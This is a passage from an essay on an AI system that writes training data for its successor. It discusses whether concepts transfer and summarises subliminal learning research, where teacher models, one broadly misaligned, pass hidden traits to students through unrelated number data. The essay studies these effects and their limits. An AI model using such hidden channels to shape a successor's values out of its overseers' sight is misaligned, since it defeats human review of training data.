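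The builder's concept may also have no single counterpart in the successor. Suppose the successor has one feature for round bodies that orbit the Sun and another for bodies that have cleared their orbits. Either could count as the counterpart of the builder's concept of a planet. If the builder chooses the first, it may have replaced its concept with a different one, which is Strawson's objection to Carnap.

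### The successor still has to learn

The successor's concepts come from training, just as the builder's did. The builder can't write a concept directly into the new weights, so it is as uncertain about the results as a developer training a model externally. Even if the builder can read its own activations, that helps little, because the concept it wants to shape is forming in another network.

One advantage of training from scratch over revising an existing concept is that a model trained only on the broader use of "planet" would have no old associations to suppress, unlike the people in Fischer's studies. But the builder would have to find and rewrite the relevant passages in an enormous body of text, including those that imply the old definition without stating it.

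### Traits the builder did not choose

A model that writes training data for its successor may pass on traits that don't appear in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed replies that contained anything else and fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student whose teacher was obsessed with cats and who could reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favorite animal.

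In the best-known version, GPT-4.1 nano originally named the owl as its favorite animal 12 percent of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher that favored owls, it did so more than 60 percent of the time. A teacher fine-tuned on insecure code also passed on some of its broad misalignment through numbers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Placing the numbers in a model's context, without training, did not have this effect. Traits also generally did not pass between models that had started from different weights.

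The importance of shared starting weights has a fairly simple explanation. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and acquiring the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small vector d. Let g be the gradient of the model's output on some unrelated input, which shows how the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d. If training reduces the squared difference between the outputs, the student's first step is

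step = learning rate × (g · d) × g

The part of this step that points along d is proportional to (g · d)², which can't be negative. Suppose d is (1, 0), g is (0.6, 0.8) and the learning rate is 0.5. The step is 0.5 × 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.18, 0.24), so the student has moved 18% of the way along d, the teacher's change. If the student had started from different weights, the same input would have had a different gradient, and the first weight might have had nothing to do with owls.

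Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, but only for a single small training step. Their proof doesn't establish how strong the effect will be over a whole training run. Language models learn from sampled tokens instead of exact outputs, so for them the argument holds only on average.

Later work has repeated the effect and narrowed its likely scope. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and demonstrated it in Qwen2.5 7B. Simon Schrodi and colleagues showed it in Gemma 3 4B and traced it mainly to the few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have made different choices. Rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

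*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* goes further and attributes the effect in open models to LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, the kind of adapter training used in SEAL. If this is right, a company that trains all of a successor's weights may face less risk from the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily test this explanation on the models where the effect is most reliable. Adapters can't be the whole explanation, because another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments found the effect in a small image network trained in full. The network learned to recognize more than half of a set of handwritten digits after training only on images of random noise, paired with outputs from its teacher that were unrelated to digits.

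These experiments concern preferences and abilities, and none tested whether a concept's boundaries can pass to a student this way. If they can, an agent that has decided its successor should use a narrow concept of harm might write careful examples of that concept and still pass on some of its own broad one through data on other subjects. The examples could well outweigh this influence, but it would still fail the source test because it would come from the agent's weights, regardless of what the agent had judged to be better.

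A builder could reduce the risk by starting its successor from different weights or by using data from an unrelated model. But the two models would then lack many of the shared representations that make it easy to translate between them, which would remove much of the reason for calling the successor's concepts the builder's own.
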